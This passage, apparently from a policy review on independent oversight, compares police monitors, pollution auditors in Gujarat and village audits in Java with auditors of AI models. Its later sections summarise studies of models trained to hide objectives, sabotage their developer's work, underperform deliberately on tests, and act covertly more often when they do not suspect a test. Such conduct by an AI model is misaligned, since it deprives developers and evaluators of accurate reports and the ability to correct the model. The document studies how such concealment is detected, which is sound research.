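Perhaps the most useful difference between these studies is in who changes. In the factory and device studies, a different person arrived, but the auditing company or agency stayed and kept its files and its experience of the site. The accounting studies measure the tenure of the whole firm, so a change of auditor usually means losing both the people and the files. This suggests that an oversight body should rotate its staff and keep the organisation in place. Rotation would suit a large monitoring team or an organisation that tests AI models over several years, since a newcomer to a developer's internal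 systems has a lot to learn. It would do less for a monitorship built around one person, such as Warshaw's in Oakland.

The European Union decided that changing the partner in charge of an audit was not enough, because the firm would still have an interest in keeping the client. None of these studies covers court monitors, so the size of any familiarity effect in a police monitorship is unknown.

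### Police departments with and without a monitor

The studies of police are about whether oversight changes the overseen body. Goh (2020) compared killings by police across more than 900 US departments from 2000 to 2016. Thirty-six had faced some kind of federal intervention, and the rest were the comparison group. Official figures miss about half of these deaths, so Goh used Fatal Encounters, a database compiled from public records, news reports and volunteers' contributions.

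Killings by police fell by 29 per cent in departments where a court had appointed a monitor to oversee a consent decree. Decrees without a monitor made no significant difference. Killings rose by 85 per cent in departments that had only received a Justice Department letter recommending changes, which the police were free to ignore. Goh suggests that police may have seen the letter as a slap on the wrist. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect this result from persuasion with no penalty behind it.

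The main objection to this conclusion is that federal intervention usually follows a notorious incident, so killings might have fallen anyway. But that should also apply to the departments that got a decree without a monitor or only a letter, so comparing these groups is more informative than the 29 per cent alone. The small sample is harder to dismiss. The 36 departments were divided among several kinds of intervention, leaving only a few in each group, and a handful of deaths in a small city can produce a very large percentage. The letters were also mainly a policy of George W. Bush's administration, so they went out in different years from many of the decrees. For these reasons, the figure of 85 per cent is weak evidence.

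Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017), in *Police consent decrees and section 1983 civil rights litigation*, counted civil rights lawsuits against the authorities in 23 places that had come under federal intervention, and found a modest reduction. Every place was a target of intervention, so they compared periods before, during and after a decree. The benefit may not last in the long term, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, *John L. Worrall*.

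The main reason for doubt, as with killings, is that lawsuits may die down after a scandal. The number of suits also depends on whether local lawyers think they can win. Improving Police (2017), a blog on police reform, reproduces a passage in which the researchers accepted that many other things could explain the fall.

Oversight could also do harm if officers respond by doing less. *Policing the Police* (2020), by the economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer, examined crime after federal and state investigations of police departments. It compared crime in each city before and after an investigation began, and with crime in other cities. Homicides and total crime fell, on average, after investigations that did not follow a notorious incident, but rose sharply after the five that did, in Baltimore, Chicago, Cincinnati, Ferguson and Riverside, California. Devi and Fryer attributed almost 900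 extra homicides and almost 34,000 other serious crimes to those five investigations, and thought the increase happened because officers had reduced their activity. In Chicago, recorded contacts between police and the public fell by almost 90 per cent in the month after the investigation was announced.

The effect of an investigation is difficult to separate from that of the killing and protests that led to it. Devi and Fryer reported no similar rise in crime in cities that had a notorious killing but no investigation, which supports their view that the investigations caused the rise. However, the Justice Department may have investigated the cities where anger was greatest. Chicago officers also had to start filling in a longer form for each stop that winter, which gave them another reason to make fewer stops.

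Chanin and Sheats looked for the same withdrawal by officers in places under federal investigation and found no evidence of it, although officers in interviews often said it happened. In Los Angeles, police stops roughly doubled under the consent decree. Officers may pull back only when an investigation follows a public outcry, and an average across many cities could miss this. Devi and Fryer's evidence is also a weak argument against monitors, because it concerns the arrival of investigators, and a monitor normally starts much later.

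A drop in police stops may not be a loss. Campbell, who studied the 2011 federal investigation of Seattle's police, points out that researchers know fairly little about which police activities reduce crime and which a department could cut without harm.

### After the monitor leaves

*Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (Chanin, 2015) followed three police departments after federal oversight ended. Eleven departments had completed their reforms by then, but only Pittsburgh, Washington and Cincinnati were willing or able to provide the data.

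Pittsburgh's decree lasted from 1997 to 2002. Researchers from the Vera Institute of Justice, a non-profit, visited the department in the following year or so and found the main reforms intact, though officers resented how the government had imposed them. But residents made an average of 822 allegations a year against officers in the six years after the decree, up from 556 during it, and internal discipline became rarer over the same period. Officers used force about 1,030 times a year in 2003 to 2005 and about 1,430 times a year in 2006 to 2012, even though crime was falling.

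Robert McNeilly, the chief who had carried out the reforms, left in January 2006, when a new mayor took office. He had offered to stay and help his successor settle in, but the mayor's spokesperson said the new chief was "more than qualified" to continue the programmes. After protesters complained about the police at a summit in 2009, a later mayor went to court to keep documents from the city's civilian review board and replaced five of its seven members. This removed much of the department's remaining outside scrutiny. Pittsburgh would have looked like a success in an evaluation that stopped after one year.

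Washington's results were mixed. Its monitor was Michael Bromwich, who later oversaw Apple. He wrote in his last report, in 2008, that the reforms were "now embedded" in the police department's policies and practices. Allegations against officers rose from 771 in 2007 to 1,259 in 2009, and more than 90 officers were arrested between 2009 and 2012. But excluding suits about mass arrests at protests, lawsuits over force stayed steady, and the city paid out less on them.

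Cincinnati's improvement lasted. Officers used force 46 per cent less often in 2012 than in 2002, when federal oversight began, while crime rates changed little. Complaints kept falling after oversight ended in 2007, although the city had made it much easier to complain. Besides its agreement with the Justice Department, Cincinnati had a settlement with community groups and the police union, which also covered how the police fought crime and dealt with residents. These groups had something like the role that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for third parties. This may be why the reforms survived, but evidence from one city is not enough to prove it.

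Chanin had no comparison group and draws no conclusions about cause. He reports trends in three cities that agreed to share their records, and departments with worse results may have been less willing to share theirs. Complaints are also hard to interpret, because they can rise when officers behave worse or when residents find complaining easier and expect someone to listen. Washington made its complaint process simpler during the reforms, though Chanin doubts that this would cause a sudden jump in complaints years later. The evidence from Pittsburgh is more convincing, since complaints, recorded force and assaults on officers all rose there while discipline declined.

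Other reviews agree that reforms are easier to achieve than to keep. Journalists from Frontline and the *Washington Post* examined 16 departments in 2015 and found that training and standards had improved, but that these gains could fall apart if police and city leaders lost interest. Frontline's *With Program in Peril, DOJ Evaluates Police Reform* adds that the Justice Department had kept few records and had never fully evaluated the programme. Walker, in a review of the research, concludes that decrees have generally achieved significant reforms, though these have eroded somewhat in certain departments. Results vary even during oversight. In Chicago, where a decree began in 2019, the Manhattan Institute's *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working* found no appreciable effect so far on police conduct or public opinion of the department.

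Chanin recommends that settlements require departments to publish figures on force, discipline and lawsuits, and that monitors set goals for these results instead of checking only procedures. PORAC, a police officers' association that wants quicker exits from oversight, takes a similar position in *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026), which calls for decrees to move "from compliance to results".

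Even with better figures, researchers would lack a good comparison group, but the Justice Department may have inadvertently created one. It abandoned its planned decrees for Louisville and Minneapolis, arguing that such agreements amount to expensive micromanagement of local police (The Marshall Project, 2025). Both cities lost their decrees because the administration changed, regardless of whether their police had improved, so researchers could compare them with cities whose decrees had already reached a judge. Louisville is the better case because Minneapolis still has its state settlement, but with only one city, a single bad year could determine the result.

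## Experiments on who chooses and pays the auditor

In 2009 the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, let four economists assign auditors at random, which avoids most of the problems with comparison groups. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the effects of no longer letting factories choose or pay their pollution auditors. The experiment provides the strongest evidence on who should appoint and pay an overseer, though pollution audits are simpler than most oversight.

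### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered each plant with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that the plant hired and paid. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons and took samples of air and waste water. They sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could fine or close plants that broke pollution limits.

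The scheme had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But the plant still chose the auditor, so a firm known for leniency could expect more work, and a plant could look for another lenient firm when the three years were up. Compulsory rotation did little good here, as Stigler's theory would predict.

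The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about $800. Some people said a report could be bought for $200. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

The trial covered all 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that needed this kind of audit. Most were textile factories. The researchers put 233 of them into a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, the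 fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at some of the plants in the old system, whose auditors did not expect them. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains.

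The legal limit for airborne dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded it, but backchecks found that 59 per cent did. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the backcheck readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, presumably because writing down a number that just passed was cheaper than taking a sample.

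Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings in the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Auditors were still not completely honest, since 39 per cent of their dust readings fell just under the limit, against 14 per cent of the backchecks. About three plants in ten submitted no audit in a typical year, which could have distorted the comparison, but adjusting for this made the fall in false reports only slightly smaller.

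I find the comparison between reports by the same firms the most convincing. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, a firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the plant than when the plant had hired it. The new system therefore did more than attract better auditors. This result is less certain when the researchers also subtract the backcheck readings, because far fewer plants had them.

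About six months after the last audits, a survey of both groups found that plants in the new system polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. It was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. These plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties, as the board threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than a tenth of cases just above it.

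The estimate also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the effect shrank by a third to nearly a half. They thought these readings were genuine because the plants had records of breaking the limits.

### Which part of the package worked

The new system changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and whether anyone checked the work. The trial had too few plants to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that all of them would work alone. Without backchecks, auditors paid a higher fee could keep the extra money or give some of it back to the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, audit firms would have a reason to seem lenient even with backchecks. In the fee calculation described earlier, random assignment stops the client from dismissing an honest auditor, and backchecks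 raise the chance that concealment is discovered.

The data offer some clues about which parts of the new system mattered. Higher pay is unlikely to explain the result by itself, because the average fee rose by about $420, while taking all the samples cost audit firms about $520 more than not taking them. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because reported pollution jumped in the new system at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, but not in the old one. However, auditors were also randomly reassigned to plants at that point, so the bonus may not explain the whole jump.

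Backchecks may also work when the client still chooses and pays the auditor. During the surprise measurements, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants in the old system, apparently because they realised that someone might check there too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If it holds up, it is important for other kinds of oversight, because adding a second measurement is usually easier than taking the choice of overseer away from a company or a city.

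The trial does not show whether fees or familiarity did more harm. Plants in the new system no longer chose or paid their auditors, and the allocation changed each year, so any personal ties would have weakened along with the financial ones. The cluster of readings just under the limit looks more like deliberate fabrication than the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues describe. The Gujarat trial is therefore good evidence about auditors who knowingly give clients the result they pay for, but weaker evidence about auditors who sincerely come to believe that result.

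### After the trial

3ie, which helped to fund the study, reports in *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* that the board approved changes to its scheme in 2012 and issued a new version in January 2015. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random, so neither the plants nor the board's officials can choose them. Plants pay a fixed price, and experts recheck the auditors' work. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the random assignment and rechecking as part of what the trial tested.

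Nobody appears to have repeated the trial's measurements under the permanent scheme. The closest evidence is *Other important issues* (2022), a review by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, which examined the audit reports of 26 large plants, including power stations and refineries. Only six reports estimated the plant's total air pollution, and five of those estimates were wrong. Some readings in the reports did not match the board's own inspections or the automatic sensors on the chimneys. The board had not raised the missing estimates with the auditors, and the public could not see the reports. The review concluded that these gaps defeated "the very purpose" of the scheme.

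This suggests that random assignment cannot make up for a regulator that does not read the reports carefully. The state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, although the number of permits it had issued more than tripled between 2008 and 2020. The review does not prove that auditors went back to inventing figures, because it did not measure whether the mismatches favoured the plants, and the trial had studied much smaller factories.

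In Surat, the researchers have since helped to test a market in permits to emit dust, using sensors that send readings continuously. Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than plants outside it. Sensors remove the need to trust a visiting auditor, at least for pollutants they can measure.

Other Indian authorities have copied parts of the design. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) chose auditors at random from a panel, paid them itself and charged plants a set fee. It exempted moderately polluting plants that submitted an audit from its routine inspections. Skipping these inspections saves money but removes an independent reading that could expose a false audit.

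The national rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August, require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. They also let auditors accept audits assigned by a plant's owner, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules bar auditors from having other business with the plant but do not address the conflict of interest that payment creates. Debadityo Sinha of the legal research group Vidhi told the outlet that the scheme depends on how strict and independent the agency in charge of the auditors is. Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit* reports that the government has since given that job to the National Productivity Council, a body under the commerce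 ministry.

### Laboratory tests of choice and bias

Laboratory experiments can change who chooses the auditor while keeping everything else the same. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, varied who could hire and fire the auditor in experimental markets, where they could directly count how often auditors gave up their independence. Auditors did so less often when investors, rather than managers, had the power to hire and fire them. So who chooses the auditor matters even without the backchecks and bonuses used in Gujarat. However, real shareholders are more numerous and less attentive than a few people in a laboratory, and may approve whichever firm the managers recommend.

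In the 2010 experiments by Moore and colleagues, taking a side biased people's private judgements even when they had clear incentives to be accurate. These private judgements were consistent with their public ones, which suggests that the participants believed what they had said and were not knowingly shading the truth to please their side.

Rewarding accuracy therefore seems to have helped in Gujarat but did not remove the bias in the laboratory. One explanation is that the Gujarat auditors knew the right answer or could easily have found it out. An auditor who invents dust readings can stop once accurate readings earn more, but someone who has sincerely overestimated a company's value does not know which way to correct the estimate. Real oversight usually involves both kinds of work. For a police monitor, counting late investigations is similar to sampling dust, while deciding whether an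 officer's use of force was reasonable is closer to the laboratory task.

For judgements of that kind, the remedy would have to keep the overseer from taking a side in the first place. Laboratory experiments are short and have low stakes, so they probably leave out both the pressures of a long relationship and the professional habits that might help overseers resist them.

### Certain audits in Indonesian villages

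Gujarat's plants already faced an audit every year, so the trial could not show what happens when audits become more frequent. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested this in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each was about to build a road with a government grant, typically about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 per cent of such projects. Olken arranged for officials in 283 of the villages to learn, before building began, that their project was certain to be audited.

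Olken measured theft by sending in a separate team after the roads were finished. Engineers dug samples out of each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, surveyors asked local suppliers about prices, and interviewers asked villagers what they had earned. The team also built test roads to learn how much material is normally lost in honest construction. The gap between the team's cost estimate and the village's accounts averaged 24 per cent of spending.

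Making an audit certain cut the missing share by about eight percentage points. Almost 20 per cent was still missing in the audited villages, perhaps because the auditors mostly found faulty paperwork, which could not prove theft. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, so some may have switched to a form of favouritism that the auditors were less likely to punish. A body that knows exactly when an audit will come and what it will cover can adapt to it.

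Olken also tested monitoring by ordinary villagers. Hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but had little effect on theft overall. Less money went missing from wages, which villagers had a personal reason to check, but the amount missing from materials did not fall. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, because village leaders otherwise steered them towards their supporters. These results are a warning for Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal to bring in third parties. A union or residents' group is most likely to watch closely where its own members lose money, and the overseen body should not be able to choose who takes part.

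Gujarat's plants were audited every year, but most of the reports were worthless for enforcement because the auditors depended on the plants. The Indonesian auditors worked for the central government, and making their visits certain had a clear effect. More audits are therefore likely to help only if the auditor is already reasonably independent. Neither trial tested greater auditor independence and more certain audits together.

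### Police monitors, company monitors and AI evaluators

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply outside Gujarat. Auditors there measured physical quantities, many firms could do the work, and the reports went to a regulator that could impose real penalties. Other kinds of overseer only partly meet these conditions.

A second team measuring the same chimney can expect to get a similar number. Some police data can be checked in the same way, such as whether a department finished an investigation within 180 days. For judgements about force, a second reviewer could rate a sample of the same cases without seeing the monitor's ratings. Two careful people may still disagree, so this backcheck would detect a pattern of leniency more reliably than a single error. In corporate monitoring, Microsoft's technical documents were easy to test, but Apple's attitude to antitrust law was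 not.

AI evaluators fall between these cases. Another team can rerun a fixed set of test questions if it gets the same version of the model and the same settings. But there is no standard limit, like the 150 milligrams per cubic metre for dust, for judging whether a model is safe enough to release. Where a developer has set itself a numerical threshold, researchers could check whether results cluster just below it, as the dust readings did, but they would need many results and there are few models.

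Random assignment also needs enough people who can do the job. Gujarat had more volunteers than places in both years, and a pollution auditor can learn a textile factory quickly. Police monitoring relies on a small group of specialists, as the careers of Warshaw and Bromwich show. Where an overseer needs a year to learn the work, assigning a new one every year would waste much of that learning, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases. For advanced AI models, choosing at random among two or three qualified organisations would change little, and the developer would still control access.

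Court monitors already have much of the protection that the Gujarat auditors lacked, because the police cannot dismiss them, so the more useful part of the trial for them is the flat fee. A fixed price for an agreed piece of work would avoid the trouble that Bromwich's hourly rate caused at Apple, but it would also tempt the monitor to do less, so the work would need a backcheck. Facebook's privacy assessors, whom the company chose and paid, were much closer to Gujarat's old system. A draw from a regulator's panel looks more promising for them than for any other overseer discussed so far.

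Even honest reports change little if nobody acts on them. About one in ten of the Gujarat plants had its electricity or water cut off at least once in the year before the trial, so the threat of a cutoff was credible. For years, Oakland's monitors and Facebook's assessors had much weaker enforcement behind them. Most voluntary AI evaluators report first to the developer, which can ignore them. Changing who pays these evaluators might make their reports more accurate without making any model safer.

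Olken's experiment in Indonesian villages offers some hope that overseers can be effective without a strong regulator behind them. Criminal cases against village officials were rare, but auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and Olken thought the shame could be a substantial punishment. This requires the overseer to be free to publish. Officials in Java could not stop the auditors from reading out the results, but an AI developer that controls publication often could.

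## Experiments on what an AI auditor needs to see

In the Gujarat trial, every auditor could sample the same chimney, whoever paid the fee. People who audit AI models may get very different levels of access. Some have the same chat window as any customer, while others can read the model's private reasoning, retrain it or study the numbers inside it. Researchers have tested how much access matters in experiments called auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

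### Kinds of access

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to produce text. Training sets the weights, so an auditor cannot simply read through them as Microsoft's and Huawei's overseers read source code. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what outsiders can learn from each kind of access.

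An auditor using the public interface sees what an ordinary customer sees. If a filter blocks a dangerous question, the auditor cannot tell whether the model could have answered it. A developer can solve this by switching off the filters or supplying a version of the model without refusal training. The auditor can then measure what the model can do and how much the safeguards block.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the raw text can help an auditor tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability, refused or held back. Fine-tuning, a small amount of extra training on examples the auditor chooses, can bring out abilities that questions alone do not. It also shows what abilities customers could bring out if the developer lets them fine-tune the model.

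An auditor who has the weights can also study activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. For example, the auditor can look for patterns that accompany lying and alter them to see whether the model behaves differently. Researchers call this white-box access. Black-box access covers anything done by sending text and reading what comes back, even with the safeguards off and the reasoning visible. Grey-box access falls in between and includes fine-tuning and partial views of the model's internals.

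*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) concludes that training data alone is rarely enough for a rigorous audit, because the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on how the developer trains them. The data can still help an auditor trace where a flaw came from.

An auditor can learn things from company records and staff that no test of the model would reveal, such as whether the developer found a danger and released the model anyway. How the auditor gets this material also matters. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a review of auditing in other fields, cites research that partly attributed shortcomings in audits to managers screening the documents and interviews beforehand.

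### A model with a hidden objective

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* (2024) that outside auditors need to do more than question a model and read its answers. Charnock and colleagues, who draw on that work, explain that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of what people might type into a model. Black-box tests have also been unreliable at finding backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger.

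In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Developers often train a model using a second program, called a reward model, that scores its answers. The researchers wrote documents about an invented Oxford study that claimed all reward models shared 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that include chocolate. They trained Claude on these documents, then trained it to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude's hidden objective as pleasing the reward model.

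*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the model and three found the objective. Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helped, but access to the training data seems to have been important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier successes at this task, including those of AI auditors, depended on that access.

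Some text-only tricks also worked on the original model. When Marks and colleagues asked it to complete a passage explaining why "the assistant" behaved strangely, 11.4 per cent of its completions revealed something about reward model biases. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model built from Llama 3.3, whose weights are public, and trained harder to conceal its objective. The same trick almost never worked on this model. The researchers did find a feature, a recurring pattern of activity inside the model, that appeared when the model acted on one of its odd preferences. They did not run a game with auditors, so nobody knows whether this clue would have led a team to the model's objective.

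In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the original Claude model with AI auditors and a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Without any training data, auditors with the tool found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with under 3 per cent for those without it. Looking inside the model can therefore partly make up for missing data, although most attempts still failed. The tool also invents details, so users have to check its output.

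More data did not always help. Auditors who could search only the early training documents did better than those who could search everything. Those with access to everything mostly searched the later data, apparently because they expected the problem to have started late in training.

### Saboteurs, hidden abilities and quirks

Other games have used newer models or different flaws. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a shortened version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions were harmless. An AI auditor held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and an Anthropic employee then had two hours to review the results.

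He classified all five models correctly and put the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company above 97 per cent. The AI auditor alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that its goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

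Auditors did much worse against models trained to conceal their abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute gave a team of three or four people five models. Two deliberately did badly on some tests and three were honest. The team had 160 person-hours and could question the models and study their activations. It identified one of the two underperforming models, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three honest models.

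The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and classified two correctly, slightly fewer than coin tosses would have averaged. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both concealers, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team could not tell them apart. Fine-tuning could still be very useful to an auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, since that may not require telling concealers from honest models.

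*AuditBench* covers more cases, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests or flattery of the user. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. With an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58 per cent. With this tool, another AI wrote many varied openings, and the model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

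White-box tools did less well. Five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models easiest to audit, but they made the auditor slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing. No tool of any kind helped much on the models hardest to audit.

One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The auditor rarely found it by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model began to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

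These results weaken the argument that an auditor always needs to see inside a model. They do not mean that a chat window is enough, because the most successful tools needed more control over the text than a chat window gives. The results also depend on the auditor's skill. In one case a white-box tool gave the auditor a strong clue by pointing to programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions. A more capable auditor might have followed up on the clue.

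AI auditors also often accuse sound models. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor had to decide whether a model had a hidden quirk. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor cleared an unmodified model in only 8 per cent of attempts. With two other sets of instructions, it cleared the model about half the time. Researchers cannot detect this problem with a game that contains only flawed models.

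### Models that recognise a test

Models can behave differently when they conclude that they are in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, makes this its main argument for giving outsiders more access.

Its best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model as it worked. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, the rate at which it acted covertly rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An auditor who takes o3's ordinary test results at face value could therefore underestimate how often it would misbehave in real use.

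A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In Anthropic's study, the tool that translates activations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test in 16 per cent of conversations in an exercise about destructive coding, though the model never said so. The figure was 26 per cent on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1 per cent in ordinary use.

Nobody can observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the tool indirectly. Its readings tended to fall when they made the test questions more realistic and rose when they strengthened the model's internal signs of suspicion. This makes the tool credible for comparing tests, but they warn that a reading of 20 per cent does not mean the model suspects a test 20 per cent of the time.

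Apollo wants outside evaluators to have, at a minimum, access to raw reasoning text, fine-tuning, activations and versions with fewer safeguards. It also proposes that they get whatever access the company's own testers had, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo's own work would benefit from these rules, but Anthropic found similar effects in its own models, so the evidence does not rest on Apollo's word alone. The o3 experiment required researchers to edit the model's reasoning but not to see its weights. It therefore supports more than black-box access, while the case for access to activations rests mainly on a model's unwritten suspicions.

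### Theft, trade secrets and simpler models

Developers have reasons to refuse access. Even partial access can let an evaluator work out details of a model's design, and Charnock and colleagues note that people who test several companies' models could carry knowledge from one company to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time and can delay a release.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists seven kinds of risk from such access, including theft of the model, tampering, stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the work ends. Google supported the project, and staff of AI companies took part in its workshops. Even so, the study does not argue for keeping evaluators out. It recommends safeguards matched to each kind of access, such as time limits and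 giving evaluators only what they need.

The risk of theft is a strong reason not to send an evaluator a copy of the weights, but a weaker reason to refuse to let the evaluator analyse activations on the developer's own servers or visit its offices, as Charnock and colleagues suggest.

An auditor of a simpler system may only need to query it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. One copy, for example, underestimated the danger to a particular group of patients. The AI auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only submit patient data and read the predictions, but it found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. For two models without planted flaws, also seeing the weights hardly improved its description of how they worked.

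However, 60 per cent of the 1,089 problems that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. Most of these were real irregularities too small to pass, but 15 per cent of the 1,089 were not in the model at all. These models also had only 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure. A language model accepts any text, so an auditor cannot search it nearly as thoroughly.

Outsiders with no special access can also notice things that insiders miss. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that researchers and users often see behaviour in real use that may never appear in controlled tests.

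### Proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they match to the standards in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, with safeguards off and reasoning visible | Outline of training topics, standing instructions to the model, summary of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
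| AL2 | As AL1, plus fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each word | As AL1, plus detailed testing methods and settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | As AL2, plus full access to activations | As AL2, plus detailed account of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the results |

Even AL1 gives evaluators far more access than a customer gets, and more time than some evaluators have had. Two outside organisations received less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already provide AL2. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a model whose weights were secret.

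The games broadly support this order, because fine-tuning helped uncover concealed abilities while white-box tools gave mixed results. They are weaker evidence of how much time an audit needs. Treutlein's auditor needed two hours and Taylor's team failed after 240 person-hours, so how hard the flaw was to find mattered more than the time spent.

### What planted flaws leave out

Researchers plant a flaw by training a model briefly on one subject, which can leave clear traces inside it. A flaw that develops over months of ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results vary with how researchers train the flawed model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps in a game would help with behaviour nobody planted. Real flaws could also be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform,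 whereas a model that planned this itself might reveal the plan in its reasoning.

In an auditing game, someone also knows the answer and can tell the auditors whether they were right, but a real auditor who finds nothing cannot tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor. Planting a flaw in a copy of the real model and auditing both would at least show whether the auditor can catch that kind of flaw. Treutlein's auditor similarly examined sabotaging and harmless versions of Claude side by side.

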